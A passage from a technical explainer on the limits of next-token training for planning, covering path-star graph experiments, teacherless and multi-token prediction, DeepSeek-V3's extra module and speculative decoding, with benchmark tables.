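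Some of the difficulty comes from the one-way attention of ordinary language models, in which each position can use only earlier ones. Suppose the edge E F appears before D E in the list. When the model reads E F, it hasn't yet seen what leads to E, so it needs a different rule from the one it would use if D E had come first. An encoder–decoder model reads the whole question in both directions, then writes its answer under teacher forcing. It learned the task with shuffled edges in at most 5 of 11 runs, and only when each training batch showed the same graph with different goals. A model with two-way attention throughout, trained to restore hidden parts of the answer, learned the task far more reliably. Frydenlund also proved that a standard one-way transformer can represent a solution, but not that training will find one. In these experiments, training never found one when the edges were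 fully shuffled.

It did a year later. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, trained small one-way transformers on 100 million freshly generated examples, 500 times as many as Bachmann and Nagarajan used. In the standard format the models still failed, even with only nine nodes in the graph. But several modest changes made at least the smaller graphs learnable:

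- Hiding or replacing some of the answer tokens in the input. If the model can't see D when it has to predict E, it must look further than one edge.
- Keeping the edges of each path in order, but mixing them with edges from other paths. The model can then carry the name of the first node forward as it reads, and it needs only one rule to do so.
- Naming a random node on the correct path in the question, instead of always the last one. Sometimes the named node is only one lookup away from the first step.
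- Training on graphs of several sizes, so that the model meets short paths as well as long ones.
- Training on a certain kind of branching tree and testing on ordinary path-star graphs. The models did better on the test graphs than models that had trained on them directly.

All but the first of these changes leave the Clever Hans cheat largely or entirely available, so training can succeed without removing it. Frydenlund argues that the successful changes all break the search into smaller parts that the model can learn separately. In the original format, every example requires the full search at once.

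This also casts doubt on whether the task measures planning. In one experiment, the models first had to write a list pairing each path's first node with its last, which requires following edges but not choosing between paths. They could usually identify the right nodes and order them, but they failed to pair them, and only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. The difficulty seems to be chaining several lookups in a single pass, whether or not the model has to choose a path. Frydenlund leaves open why one target token is too little to teach this.

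Each of these changes stopped working as the number of paths or their length grew, and the largest graphs that Frydenlund tried had only five paths or fifteen nodes per path. Naming a random node in the question also worked in only 3 of 20 runs when conditions were closer to the original ones, with a fixed training set, 100 possible node names and the question after the graph. Frydenlund notes that Saparov and colleagues, who trained transformers on more varied graphs, also found that learning became harder as the graphs grew.

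### A graph stored in the weights

In the original task, every example contains a new graph, and the model has to work out its structure from the input. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) instead used one enormous path-star graph for all examples and had the model memorise it. Some training examples gave a node and asked for a neighbour. Others gave the end of a path and asked for the whole path from the centre. The test used path ends that had never appeared in the whole-path examples, so the model had seen every edge of those paths but never the complete route.

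Next-token training succeeded here on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes with paths of six to ten steps. It succeeded even when Noroozizadeh and colleagues computed the loss only on the first step, a test that GPT-2 large had failed when the graph was in its input. Accuracy on new path ends reached 100 per cent in some settings and was well above chance in others, and Mamba also learned the task.

The networks had stored the graph in a more useful form than a list of edges. Training had given nodes on the same path similar embeddings, the vectors of numbers that represent nodes inside the network. A model can therefore find the first step by comparing the goal's embedding with those of the centre's neighbours and choosing the closest. This takes one operation however long the path is. The search argument implies that the networks should fail, because finding the first step seems to require up to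 ten lookups in a row.

These similarities appeared even when Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained a model only on individual edges, with no path-finding examples. When they kept the embeddings fixed at random values throughout training, the models failed at the first-step task. It remains unclear why training produces this arrangement rather than a plain list of edges, since the list is easier to learn and takes up about as much space. On large graphs, the model had to memorise each edge in both directions, and the most stable results came from adding blank tokens that gave it extra computation before answering.

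The original finding still holds, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues reproduced it in the same paper. A model can gradually arrange a fixed graph over thousands of updates, but it has to process a new graph in a single pass. Their fixed-graph result still narrows the range of cases where next-token training should fail. When planning depends on facts the model has seen many times in pretraining, the long chain of lookups may never arise. It is more likely to arise when the facts are new, as in an unfamiliar program or a proof with its own definitions.

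### Impossibility, cost or format?

Frydenlund's models learned path-star graphs with teacher forcing, one-way attention and the usual next-token loss, in several cases with the cheat still available, so next-token training can succeed on this task. But on the original format, models still performed at chance with five hundred times as much data, even for graphs of nine nodes. Nobody has shown how much data, if any amount, would be enough.

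The evidence best fits an optimisation failure that depends on the format. It occurs when the visible part of the answer makes the later tokens easy to predict, the early decision takes several dependent steps, and the data contain no simpler versions of that decision from which the model could learn those steps. The original task meets all three conditions by design.

Within that format, the training objective still affects whether a model learns to look ahead. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), which adds a loss for predicting the model's own next hidden state, reports close to 100 per cent accuracy on every path-star graph it tested, with 200,000 examples. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), a model that also learned the order of upcoming tokens solved a five-path graph that next-token and multi-token models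 both failed to solve. So a model can learn the missing steps from the same data with a different loss, but adding targets further ahead does not guarantee that it will.

How much this matters for pretraining depends on how often ordinary text has the same structure. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that stories might have it. A writer often must choose a backstory before writing the conflict it later explains. A model trained on the finished story can predict the resolution from the conflict and backstory already on the page, so it may never learn to plan a conflict around a backstory and resolution. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. Frydenlund doubts that it does, because minor changes to the puzzle remove the failure.

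Ordinary writing contains many kinds of dependencies, short and long, which is roughly what Frydenlund's successful changes added. Next-token training on it therefore seems unlikely to fail completely at teaching lookahead. We can be less confident about plans that span many steps, because the same changes stopped working on larger graphs. But teacherless training also failed on larger graphs, so difficulty with long searches isn't unique to next-token prediction.

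### The cost in open-ended tasks

In a weaker version of the problem, which may be more relevant to real text, next-token training works but may need more data than it should. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu et al., 2025) studies this in tasks with many correct answers. The paper distinguishes these from the path-star task, where it describes the failure as a breakdown that only exponential data or computation would avoid.

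One of their tasks imitates wordplay such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The last word of the joke connects spies and shoes, but the writer had to think of it first. In the artificial version, the model memorises a graph of parents and children and has to produce new triplets of two children followed by their shared parent.

The simplest way to generate a triplet is to choose the parent first and then pick two of its children. A model that did this would need to learn roughly $m \cdot n$ parent–child links, for $m$ parents with $n$ children each. But the parent comes last in the triplet, so under teacher forcing the model sees both children when it predicts the parent and can look up the neighbour they share. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that the model then has little reason to plan the parent in advance, and learns instead which second child tends to follow each first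 child. There are about $m \cdot n^2$ such pairs, so 100 parents with 50 children each give about 250,000 pairs, compared with 5,000 links.

A next-token model doesn't strictly need the larger number of links. It could infer the parent from the first child and then choose another of that parent's children, which would again take only $m \cdot n$ links. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained networks on individual edges, related nodes did end up with similar embeddings. Whether a next-token model learns this method in training is an empirical question.

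Nagarajan and colleagues measured it as the share of a model's outputs that were valid, absent from the training data and different from one another. They fine-tuned Gemma, a pretrained model with two billion parameters, on four tasks, using either the next-token loss or a mixture of next-token and teacherless losses. The mixture scored higher on all four, and nearly five times as high on the triplets and on a similar task of finding triangles in a memorised graph. They used a learning rate that favoured next-token training, so the comparison wasn't biased towards the mixture. Most of the next-token model's failures were copies of training examples.

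The other two tasks ask for a scrambled list of edges that forms a single loop or a single line when put in order. In these tasks and the triangle task, no token naturally comes first, so reversing the answer would not help, although it does with path-star graphs. A badly chosen writing order therefore can't explain the mixture's advantage on these three tasks.

The gain from the teacherless loss depends on model size. It was much smaller or absent with an 86-million-parameter GPT-2, which matches the trouble GPT-Mini had on path-star graphs. A diffusion model of similar size did better than next-token training on every task. Nagarajan and colleagues also expect the gap to shrink as the training set grows, as their counting argument implies.

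In their one test on real text, they fine-tuned GPT-2 models to summarise news articles and compared the variety of the summaries at equal quality. On one dataset, larger models trained with the teacherless loss produced slightly more varied summaries. On the other, the difference was not always noticeable, and smaller models showed no gain in variety. Like the Gemma experiments, this was fine-tuning on a single task, so it doesn't show whether the same change would help in pretraining.

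## How does multi-token prediction teach a model to look ahead?

Teacherless training hides the whole answer from the model's input. Multi-token prediction is milder because the context is still the true text. From each position, the model also has to predict tokens further ahead without being given the ones in between.

In the path-star example, where the paths are S–A–B–C and S–D–E–F and the goal is F, a model that predicts three tokens at once has to predict D, E and F from the same position. It isn't given D before it predicts E, so it can't use the Clever Hans cheat to find E. As in teacherless training, it has to work back from F.

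The extra predictions therefore train the model on the easier steps that next-token training skips. These steps can improve next-token prediction if the model learns them in its trunk, which depends partly on how the extra heads work.

### Parallel heads on a shared trunk

Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, introduced the simpler of the two main designs. At every position their model predicts the next $n$ tokens, and the loss adds up the errors on all of them:

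$$\mathcal{L}_n = -\sum_{t}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p^{(i)}_\theta(x_{t+i}\mid x_{\le t}).$$

Each prediction $p^{(i)}$ has its own head, a single transformer layer, and all the heads share an output matrix that turns their results into probabilities. During training, each head passes a gradient back to the trunk, and the sum of these gradients determines the trunk's update. An error in predicting the token four places ahead can therefore change how the trunk processes the current token.

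The model can drop the extra heads at generation time and work as an ordinary next-token model. For a fair comparison, Gloeckle and colleagues kept the parameter count equal by removing one trunk layer for each extra head. When their four-token model generates text with only the first head, it therefore uses three fewer layers than the next-token baseline, so any improvement in its text comes despite a smaller network.

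They also tried chaining the heads. In one version, each head builds on the output of the head for the previous token. In another, the network predicts the most distant token first and works back to the next token, the order that solves the path-star task. On programming benchmarks, neither version was consistently better than separate heads.

### The "New Angeles" problem

Suppose a sentence is about to name a city, and "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely. The first head gives "New" and "Los" a probability of one half each, and the second head does the same for "York" and "Angeles". Both predictions are exactly right, but drawing one word from each head independently produces "New Angeles" a quarter of the time and "Los York" another quarter. *Ideas in Inference-time Scaling can Benefit Generative Pre-training Algorithms* (2025) gives a similar example with two-word poker hands,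 where independent draws can produce "high house".

This rarely affects the finished text, because developers either drop the extra heads or check their output. *Ideas in Inference-time Scaling can Benefit Generative Pre-training Algorithms* notes that DeepSeek-V3 discards them and generates one token at a time. Gloeckle and colleagues use them for speculative decoding, in which the extra heads draft several tokens and the next-token head accepts only those that match its own predictions, so it would reject "Angeles" after "New".

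A newer method coordinates the predictions. A program normally samples a word by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and using it to select from the word probabilities. *Parallel Token Prediction for Language Models* (2025) feeds these random numbers into the network. If numbers below 0.5 select "New", a network that receives 0.3 can determine that the first word will be "New" and give "York" a probability near 1 in the same pass. The paper proves that, given the random numbers, each later token has the same distribution as in one-at-a-time generation. The network still has to compute the earlier words internally, so its capacity limits how many tokens it can coordinate.

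The main effect of independent heads on lookahead is that they require less information from the trunk than joint prediction would. Ahn, Lamb and Langford (2025), in *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens*, show this with a sequence of seven bits. The first four are random. The last three repeat the first three if the fourth bit is 1, and flip them if it is 0. After the bits 0 1 1, only two continuations are possible, 1 0 1 1 and 0 1 0 0, but each of the next four bits, taken alone, is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Four parallel heads can therefore assign every bit a probability of one half without using the first three bits, for a combined loss of 4 bits that no amount of training will reduce. A network that predicted the four bits jointly could reduce the loss to 1 bit, but only by using the first three bits.

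### Sequential modules

DeepSeek-V3 uses the other main design, which predicts the extra tokens one after another. Its first extra module combines the trunk's vector at each position with the true next token, runs the result through its own transformer layer, and predicts the token after that. Another module can then add the following true token and predict one step further. The module that predicts the second word of the city's name has "New" as input, so it can give nearly all the probability to "York".

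Ahn and colleagues argue that this fixes the mismatched words but weakens the training pressure on the trunk to look ahead. Each module has its own attention layer over all the text so far, so it can compute much of the prediction itself. In the path-star task, the module that predicts E receives D as input and can follow the edge from D to E, which makes the Clever Hans cheat available again.

Their alternative, joint multi-token prediction, also supplies the true tokens in between, but it gives them to a small module whose only other input is the trunk's vector at a single position. The module can't attend to the earlier text, so to predict E after D, it depends on whatever information about the graph the trunk has already stored in that vector.

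Ahn and colleagues compared the designs on path-star graphs, using six-layer transformers with 11 to 18 million parameters and new examples in every batch. The joint design solved graphs with two paths of five nodes, two paths of ten and five paths of five. Parallel heads solved only those with two paths of five. The DeepSeek-style modules also performed poorly, even though they added the most parameters. These results support the argument about the trunk, but only on one kind of puzzle, and Ahn and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

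On ordinary web text, the joint design made next-token prediction slightly worse. In a model with 162 million parameters, the loss rose from 3.062 to 3.100 with one extra token and to 3.119 with four. Ahn and colleagues had not adapted the design for text, so the increase may be avoidable.

### Does the loss put more weight on important tokens?

Gloeckle and colleagues offer two explanations for why extra heads might improve a model, and they call both speculative. One is that multi-token prediction gives more weight to choices that determine what comes later.

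Suppose a text runs 1 2 3 4 5 and then continues either A B C or X Y Z. In next-token training, only the letter after 5 is hard to predict. If the text continues with A B C, three-token prediction requires the model to predict A from position 3, A and B from position 4, and A, B and C from position 5. B and C are easy to predict once A is visible, but from these positions they are as uncertain as A, so the one choice accounts for six hard predictions.

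Now suppose the choice has no consequences, because the text continues B C whichever letter comes after 5. Only that letter is hard to predict, and it is a target from three positions. In general, a choice with lasting consequences appears in

$$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

terms of the loss, and one without consequences appears in $n$. For three-token prediction that is 6 against 3, and for four-token prediction 10 against 4.

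These counts measure how often a choice appears in the loss, not how much the model can learn about it. If the choice between A and X is random, no feature of the earlier text can reduce any of the six losses. If the earlier text determines the choice, as the goal does in a path-star graph, then a feature at position 5 that identifies the right branch reduces three losses there instead of one, which makes it more valuable to learn. The extra losses can improve the next-token head only through the trunk they share, so that head benefits only if the trunk, rather than the extra heads, computes the feature.

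The other explanation uses information theory. Let $X$ be the next token and $Y$ the one after it. Their entropies $H(X)$ and $H(Y)$ measure how uncertain each token is given the text so far, and their mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures how much knowing one tells us about the other. Then

$$H(X) = I(X;Y) + H(X\mid Y),$$

where $H(X\mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known. Splitting $H(Y)$ in the same way and adding the two results gives

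$$H(X) + H(Y) = 2\,I(X;Y) + H(X\mid Y) + H(Y\mid X).$$

Next-token prediction at this position involves $H(X)$, and two-token prediction involves $H(X) + H(Y)$. Gloeckle and colleagues leave out $H(Y\mid X)$ because that uncertainty arises again at the next position anyway. The remaining terms, $H(X\mid Y) + 2I(X;Y)$, count the mutual information twice.

In the city example, $X$ is "New" or "Los" and completely determines $Y$, so the mutual information is 1 bit. In a sentence that continues with "big house" or "large house" at equal odds, the choice of adjective also has 1 bit of entropy, but it doesn't help predict the next word. Next-token prediction gives the two choices equal weight, while two-token prediction counts 2 bits for the city and 1 for the adjective.

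The equation describes the uncertainty in the text itself, though, which no model can reduce, so Gloeckle and colleagues derive a version for a model's actual losses. It replaces the mutual information with a comparison between the model's joint prediction for both tokens and the product of its separate predictions. But parallel heads on their own define only that product, and if we use it as the joint prediction too, the comparison gives zero and the doubled term disappears. The joint prediction would have to come from elsewhere, such as running the next-token head twice, and this needn't agree with the second head until training reaches the optimum. The argument is a reasonable intuition about which tokens matter more, but it doesn't establish what training will do.

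Teoh looks instead at the correction that an extra head actually receives. Let $p$ be the head's early prediction for a token. Let $q$ be the model's own next-token prediction for the same token, made later, once the tokens in between are known. Let $x$ be the token that really appears, written as 1 for that token and 0 for all others. Up to multiplication by the shared output matrix, the correction is

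$$p - x = (p - q) + (q - x).$$

The part $p-q$ pulls the early prediction towards the later one. This is close to a definition of teaching lookahead, since it trains the model to anticipate what it will predict a few tokens later. The part $q-x$ comes from the later prediction's error and from randomness in which token appears. The decomposition holds for both parallel heads and sequential modules, as long as they share the output matrix.

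Teoh finds that $q-x$ is much noisier than $p-q$, increasingly so in larger models, and that it interferes with both next-token and multi-token learning. This further weakens the counting argument, because much of the extra weight on hard tokens can reach the trunk as noise. Even $p-q$ can be noisy with parallel heads. If the next word is "New", the word after it is almost certainly "York", and if it is "Los", almost certainly "Angeles". A head that must predict the second word before "New" or "Los" appears receives conflicting targets and can only learn their average.

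### Induction and polynomial arithmetic

Gloeckle and colleagues also ran two experiments on small models to see what the extra loss changes. One tested induction, the ability to complete a pattern by copying its earlier continuation. If a story has already mentioned "Mira Voss", a model with this ability can predict "Voss" the next time "Mira" appears.

"Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction" reports a test of induction, the ability to complete a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. The models had between 1 million and 1 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, and were trained on children's stories. In 100 test stories, the characters' names were replaced with random names of two tokens each, and the test measured how often a model predicted the second token of a name that had already appeared. Up to 30 million parameters, models trained to predict two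 tokens did far better than next-token models, some of which had learned practically no induction. The advantage was gone at 100 million parameters, and above that size the two-token models did worse.

Better data had much the same effect as a larger model. When Gloeckle and colleagues trained on a mixture of nine parts books to one part children's stories, the advantage of two-token prediction disappeared for all but the two smallest models. They conclude that predicting two tokens helps a model learn to move information between positions. Once the model can do that, predicting the second token of a repeated name is an ordinary next-token problem, and the extra loss no longer helps.

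So the extra loss can help a model acquire a skill that next-token training would also teach, given more capacity or better data. However, induction involves looking back rather than ahead. The extra loss also helped less with induction as models grew, so this benefit can't explain the method's results on programming benchmarks, where only larger models improved. Gloeckle and colleagues suspect that larger models gain more advanced skills in a similar way, but the induction experiment can't confirm this.

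The other experiment used arithmetic on polynomials with five coefficients. Coefficients are calculated modulo 7, so adding $3+5X$ and $6+4X$ gives $2+2X$, and $X^5$ and higher powers count as zero. The model had to evaluate expressions built from negation, addition, multiplication and composition (substituting one polynomial into another). Training problems had one to five operations, and some test problems had more.

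Multi-token prediction improved accuracy at every level of difficulty. It also helped on problems longer than any in training, although all scores on those problems were low. Changing the loss helped more than enlarging the model from 30 million to 100 million parameters. Gloeckle and colleagues ran each configuration only twice, but the pattern was the same across difficulties.

Multi-token models may outperform next-token models because they start working on a hard token at earlier positions, which is close to what Wu and colleagues call pre-caching. Gloeckle and colleagues tested this by inserting five or ten pause tokens between the question and the answer, giving the models extra positions for preparing the answer. If multi-token models were better at preparing early, their lead should have grown, but it stayed about the same. Adding blank space to programming prompts also made little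 difference, and Gloeckle and colleagues consider these tests inconclusive.

They also suggest that extra heads make it easier for a model to choose a later word first and then fit the earlier words to it. Their example is a German sentence by the poet Friedrich Hölderlin that ends "meiner durstenden Seele genügen", roughly "be enough for my thirsty soul". The verb "genügen" comes last, but it sets the grammatical case of the noun phrase before it, which determines the endings of "meiner" and "durstenden". A model that predicts four tokens at once has to represent the verb before it writes those endings. The path-star task also requires working backwards, and it is simple enough for researchers to trace how a network learns to solve it.

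### Working backwards from the goal

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained small transformers on star graphs with two paths of five nodes. They used parallel heads in training but only the next-token head to write the answer. With half a million examples, models trained to predict one extra token reached 100 per cent accuracy. Models trained only to predict the next token stayed at 50 per cent, which is chance, for every amount of data they tried.

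A second puzzle, in which the Clever Hans cheat doesn't work, tests whether the extra head helps only by making that cheat less useful. The puzzle uses a binary tree in which every node along the path has two outgoing edges, so knowing the previous node is never enough to determine the next one. Next-token models started to learn this puzzle and improved with more data and more parameters. Multi-token models were still better in most settings, especially with little data or small networks, so blocking the cheat can't be the whole explanation. But on trees the multi-token models were only more efficient learners, whereas on star graphs next-token training learned nothing useful.

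To explain the difference, Huang and colleagues analyse a much simpler network on a much smaller graph. The network has two attention layers and little else, and the graph has two paths of three nodes. If the edges are D–F, S–A, A–B and S–D, the goal is F and the centre is S, the input is

`D F S A A B S D F S`

and the model should continue with D and then F. This network can find D in two steps:

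1. In the first layer, every position looks at the token just before it. The final S therefore picks up F, the goal. The F in the edge D–F picks up D.
2. In the second layer, the final position, which now carries F, looks for another F in the input. It finds the one in the edge D–F and takes what the first layer stored there, which is D.

The network can represent this solution whichever loss we use, but training may not find it. At the start of training, the second layer spreads its attention evenly, so the network's output is a blend of what the first layer has picked up at every position. Next-token training favours updates that increase the share of D in this blend. At the final position, attending to the previous token can't increase that share, because the previous token is always the goal, while D is somewhere in the edge list. The first updates therefore push the first layer's attention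 away from the previous token and towards the rest of the list, which is the opposite of what the solution needs.

The extra head instead predicts F, the token two places ahead, which always comes directly before the final S. In the simplified network, this head reads the output of the first layer, so its correction reaches that layer without passing through the untrained second layer. Huang and colleagues call this gradient decoupling. The correction trains the first layer to look one token back. Because attention in this layer depends only on the distance between positions, the layer then looks one token back at every position, including at the F in the edge list. The next-token loss then only has to train the second layer to match one F with the other.

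This may be connected to the induction result, because the usual induction mechanism also starts with a layer that looks one token back, but neither paper tests the link. The example also fits the earlier argument about optima. Both losses allow the same solution for D, and the extra head matters because it changes the direction in which training first moves the network.

### How far the proof reaches

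Huang and colleagues prove that the first layer learns to look one token back and that the second layer then learns the matching step. The proof covers only the two-layer network, the three-node paths and one extra token, and it depends on several simplifications.

The decoupling is partly an assumption, because the proof fixes the extra head to read only the first layer. Huang and colleagues based this choice on what trained versions of the network had learned. In Gloeckle and colleagues' design, every head sits on top of the whole trunk, so the separation between layers is much less clean.

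The proof also trains the two layers separately, using only the extra head's loss in the first stage and freezing the first layer in the second. Real training minimises all the losses at once, and the proof doesn't show that the layers would then learn in the same order. It also relies on the input always putting the goal directly before the final S, which is why looking one token back finds F.

The result about next-token training gives only the direction of the first update when all the attention weights start at zero. It doesn't rule out that a network could recover later, and Frydenlund's experiments show that next-token training can succeed on path-star graphs when the data contain easier steps.

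The solution in the proof also fails on the easy part of the answer. To analyse the second step, Huang and colleagues replace the final S with D, so the correct output is now F. But the first layer still attends to the previous token, F, and the second layer again returns D. The loss on this step is high, but the gradient is almost zero, so training would hardly correct the error. The proof therefore explains how the network can learn the hard choice, but not how it learns to write the complete path.

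A larger experiment suggests that the main idea holds without most of these simplifications. Huang and colleagues trained a standard transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters on a million examples, each with five paths of five nodes. With three-token prediction, it reached 100 per cent accuracy on new graphs. With next-token prediction, it fitted 97 per cent of the training examples but got only 20 per cent of new graphs right, which is chance level. When choosing the hard node, the multi-token model attended strongly to the goal in its third and fourth layers, while the next-token model mostly attended to the centre, in its last two layers. These patterns are averages over 544 test examples. The most natural reading is that attending to the goal causes the right answer, but confirming this would require experiments that alter the attention.

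This success conflicts with the results of Ahn and colleagues, whose parallel heads failed on graphs of the same shape. Multi-token prediction also failed on a five-path graph in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*. The type of head may explain the conflict. Ahn and colleagues gave each extra head a transformer block, which can look back over the input and do some of the lookups itself. Huang and colleagues used linear heads, which can't, so the trunk had to do all the lookups. That would fit the argument about what the trunk has to store. But the two groups' networks also differed in size and training data, and nobody has isolated the effect of the heads. For now, parallel heads look like an unreliable remedy on all but the smallest graphs.

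### Countdown and 3-SAT

Huang and colleagues also tested two puzzles that are less neatly structured than graphs. In Countdown, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it could reach 19 from 11, 14, 40 and 97 by calculating (97 − 40) / (14 − 11), but a wrong first operation could make the target unreachable. In their 3-SAT puzzles, the model had to assign true or false to each of seven variables so that 45 short logical conditions all held.

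The table gives the percentage of test problems solved, averaged over three runs.

| Tokens predicted in training | Countdown | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (next-token) | 60.3 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 28.2 |
| 3 | 63.2 | 69.5 |
| 4 | 62.1 | 63.1 |
| 5 | 62.8 | 82.8 |
| 6 | 63.2 | 82.0 |
| 7 | 64.9 | 87.5 |

The difference between the two puzzles probably comes from how much the visible part of the answer reveals about the rest. In 3-SAT, each condition rules out some combination of values. Once the model can see the true values of the first few variables, the conditions often force the rest, so under teacher forcing most of the difficulty falls on the first few values, as in the path-star problem. With only seven variables, a seven-token window also covers most or all of the answer, which makes the training very similar to teacherless training. The 3-SAT models were small, with 5.3 million parameters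 and 50,000 training examples, and on binary trees multi-token prediction also helped small models with little data the most.

In Countdown, a model that sees the first operation still has to solve a smaller version of the same puzzle, so next-token training continues to give it useful practice at later steps. The network was also larger, with 85 million parameters, and was trained on a million examples. Predicting one extra token made no difference, and predicting six added less than five percentage points.

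## Does multi-token prediction help on ordinary text and code?

In a path-star graph, one token decides the whole answer, whereas in programs and prose the difficulty is spread over many tokens, most of which need little lookahead. Success on puzzles therefore doesn't settle whether extra targets help in pretraining. The main early evidence is from Gloeckle and colleagues, who in 2024 trained models of six sizes on at least 91 billion tokens of code. They compared models with equal parameter counts on short Python problems from MBPP and HumanEval. The scores below are pass@1, the percentage chance that a single generated program passes its tests.

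| Parameters | MBPP, next-token | MBPP, four-token | HumanEval, next-token | HumanEval, four-token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 billion | 4.7 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 6.8 | 7.4 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 3 billion | 11.1 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.9 | 26.0 | 12.8 | 13.8 |
| 13 billion | 26.0 | 30.5 | 14.1 | 15.8 |

Four-token prediction made the two smallest models worse and nearly all the larger ones better. The largest model solved 17 per cent more MBPP problems (4.5 percentage points) and 12 per cent more HumanEval problems (1.7 points). Gloeckle and colleagues calculated their error bars by resampling the test problems, so the bars don't show how much scores would vary between training runs. The trend across sizes is therefore better evidence than the result for any one size.

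The four-token models had three fewer trunk layers, which may partly explain why the small ones performed poorly, since three layers are a larger share of a small network.

### How far ahead is best?

Gloeckle and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens of code, varying how many future tokens the models predicted at once. Pass@1 on MBPP rose from 30.0 with next-token training to 33.8 with four tokens, then fell to 31.9 with six and 30.7 with eight. On HumanEval, four tokens raised the score from 22.8 to 24.0, but eight lowered it to 20.0. On the introductory problems of APPS, a harder benchmark, six tokens raised the score from 2.8 to 3.5, while four tokens gave the lowest score, 1.6.

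More training reduced the advantage. After a trillion tokens (four passes through the data), the four-token model still led on MBPP by 43.1 to 40.7, but the two models were level on HumanEval.

The largest gain came in models that read and wrote single bytes instead of tokens, where predicting eight bytes at once raised the MBPP score from 19.3 to 32.3. Gloeckle and colleagues take this as a sign that next-token training makes models focus on local patterns. This is plausible, since the next byte often just continues the spelling of a word. But their 314 billion bytes of training data correspond to about 116 billion tokens, so eight bytes cover only about three tokens. Much of the gain may therefore come from recovering what an ordinary tokeniser already provides.

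### Prose and mathematics

The results on natural language were mixed. Gloeckle and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens of text and averaged their scores on six standard benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. The two-token model matched the next-token model, and the four-token model was slightly worse. The researchers argue that such benchmarks are a poor test of writing ability, because the model only has to rank or recognise answers.

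They therefore also fine-tuned the models on eight summarisation datasets and used ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 100, to measure how closely the summaries matched reference summaries. Two-token training added 0.51 points to a baseline of 26.23. With 500 billion tokens of pretraining, it added only 0.28.

On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, the advantage reversed with more training. The two-token model was clearly ahead of the next-token model after 200 billion tokens but behind it after 500 billion, and the four-token model was worse at both points. Gloeckle and colleagues compare this with their induction experiment. In their account, the extra loss helps a model learn step-by-step solutions from limited data but hinders it once it has learned them.

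### One extra token in DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek (2024) tested the idea at a much larger scale for DeepSeek-V3, using two mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network for each token. The smaller model had 15.7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the larger had 228.7 billion parameters and was trained on 540 billion tokens. DeepSeek added a sequential module to each model to predict one extra token, and removed it before testing.

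| Benchmark | Small, baseline | Small, with module | Large, baseline | Large, with module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 20.7 | 26.8 | 44.5 | 53.7 |
| MBPP | 35.8 | 36.8 | 61.6 | 62.2 |
| GSM8K | 25.4 | 31.4 | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 10.7 | 12.6 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 50.0 | 53.3 | 67.5 | 66.6 |
| Next-token loss on varied text, bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.658 | 0.657 |

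At each model size, eight of nine task scores went up. That consistency is encouraging, but the size of the gains is hard to interpret. HumanEval and MBPP both consist of short Python problems, yet the large model gained 9.2 points on HumanEval and only 0.6 on MBPP. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so its gain is about 15 problems. If the extra token had made the model much better at planning programs, its MBPP score should also have risen substantially.

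The last row may be the most informative, because the models with the module predicted the next token no better on average. Better next-token prediction across the board therefore can't explain their higher scores. When several networks have nearly equal next-token losses, an extra loss can influence which one training produces, and these results fit that explanation. But they fit equally well if the module improved prediction of a few important tokens, too few to change the average.

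The full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 also predicted one extra token. DeepSeek weighted the extra loss at 0.3 for the first 10 trillion training tokens and at 0.1 for the remaining 4.8 trillion.

### Drafting tokens to save time

Extra heads can also speed up a trained model through speculative decoding. A model normally runs its whole network once for every token it writes. With a single user, most of the time in each run goes on reading the network's weights from memory, as Cui, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdaMTP*. Checking several tokens in one run therefore takes hardly longer than producing one.

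Once the extra heads have drafted a few tokens, the full network processes the whole draft in one pass. If the model always generates its most likely token, it keeps the draft up to the first token that differs from its own prediction, and replaces that token with the prediction. The output is the same as in ordinary generation.

When a model samples from its probabilities instead, it needs a rule that leaves those probabilities unchanged. Suppose the drafting head gives a token $x$ the probability $p(x)$ and the full network gives it $q(x)$. The model accepts the drafted token with probability $\min(1, q(x)/p(x))$. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the full network gives more probability than the head did, in proportion to the difference. The overall chance of acceptance is

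$$\sum_x \min\big(p(x), q(x)\big),$$

which is 1 only when the two distributions agree. If a head gives "York" and "Angeles" half the probability each, and the full network is certain of "York" after "New", the model accepts half the drafts.

Gloeckle and colleagues' four-token model generated code at three times the normal speed, accepting an average of 2.5 out of 3 drafted tokens. It generated ordinary text at 2.7 times the normal speed. DeepSeek-V3 drafts one token and accepts it 85 to 90 per cent of the time, so each run of the model yields an average of nearly 1.9 tokens. DeepSeek measured 1.8 times the normal speed.

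High acceptance rates don't imply much foresight. Many tokens, such as the end of a long word or a closing bracket, are easy to guess two or three places ahead. DeepSeek-V3's module also takes the first new token as input before it drafts the second.

### Why developers adopted it

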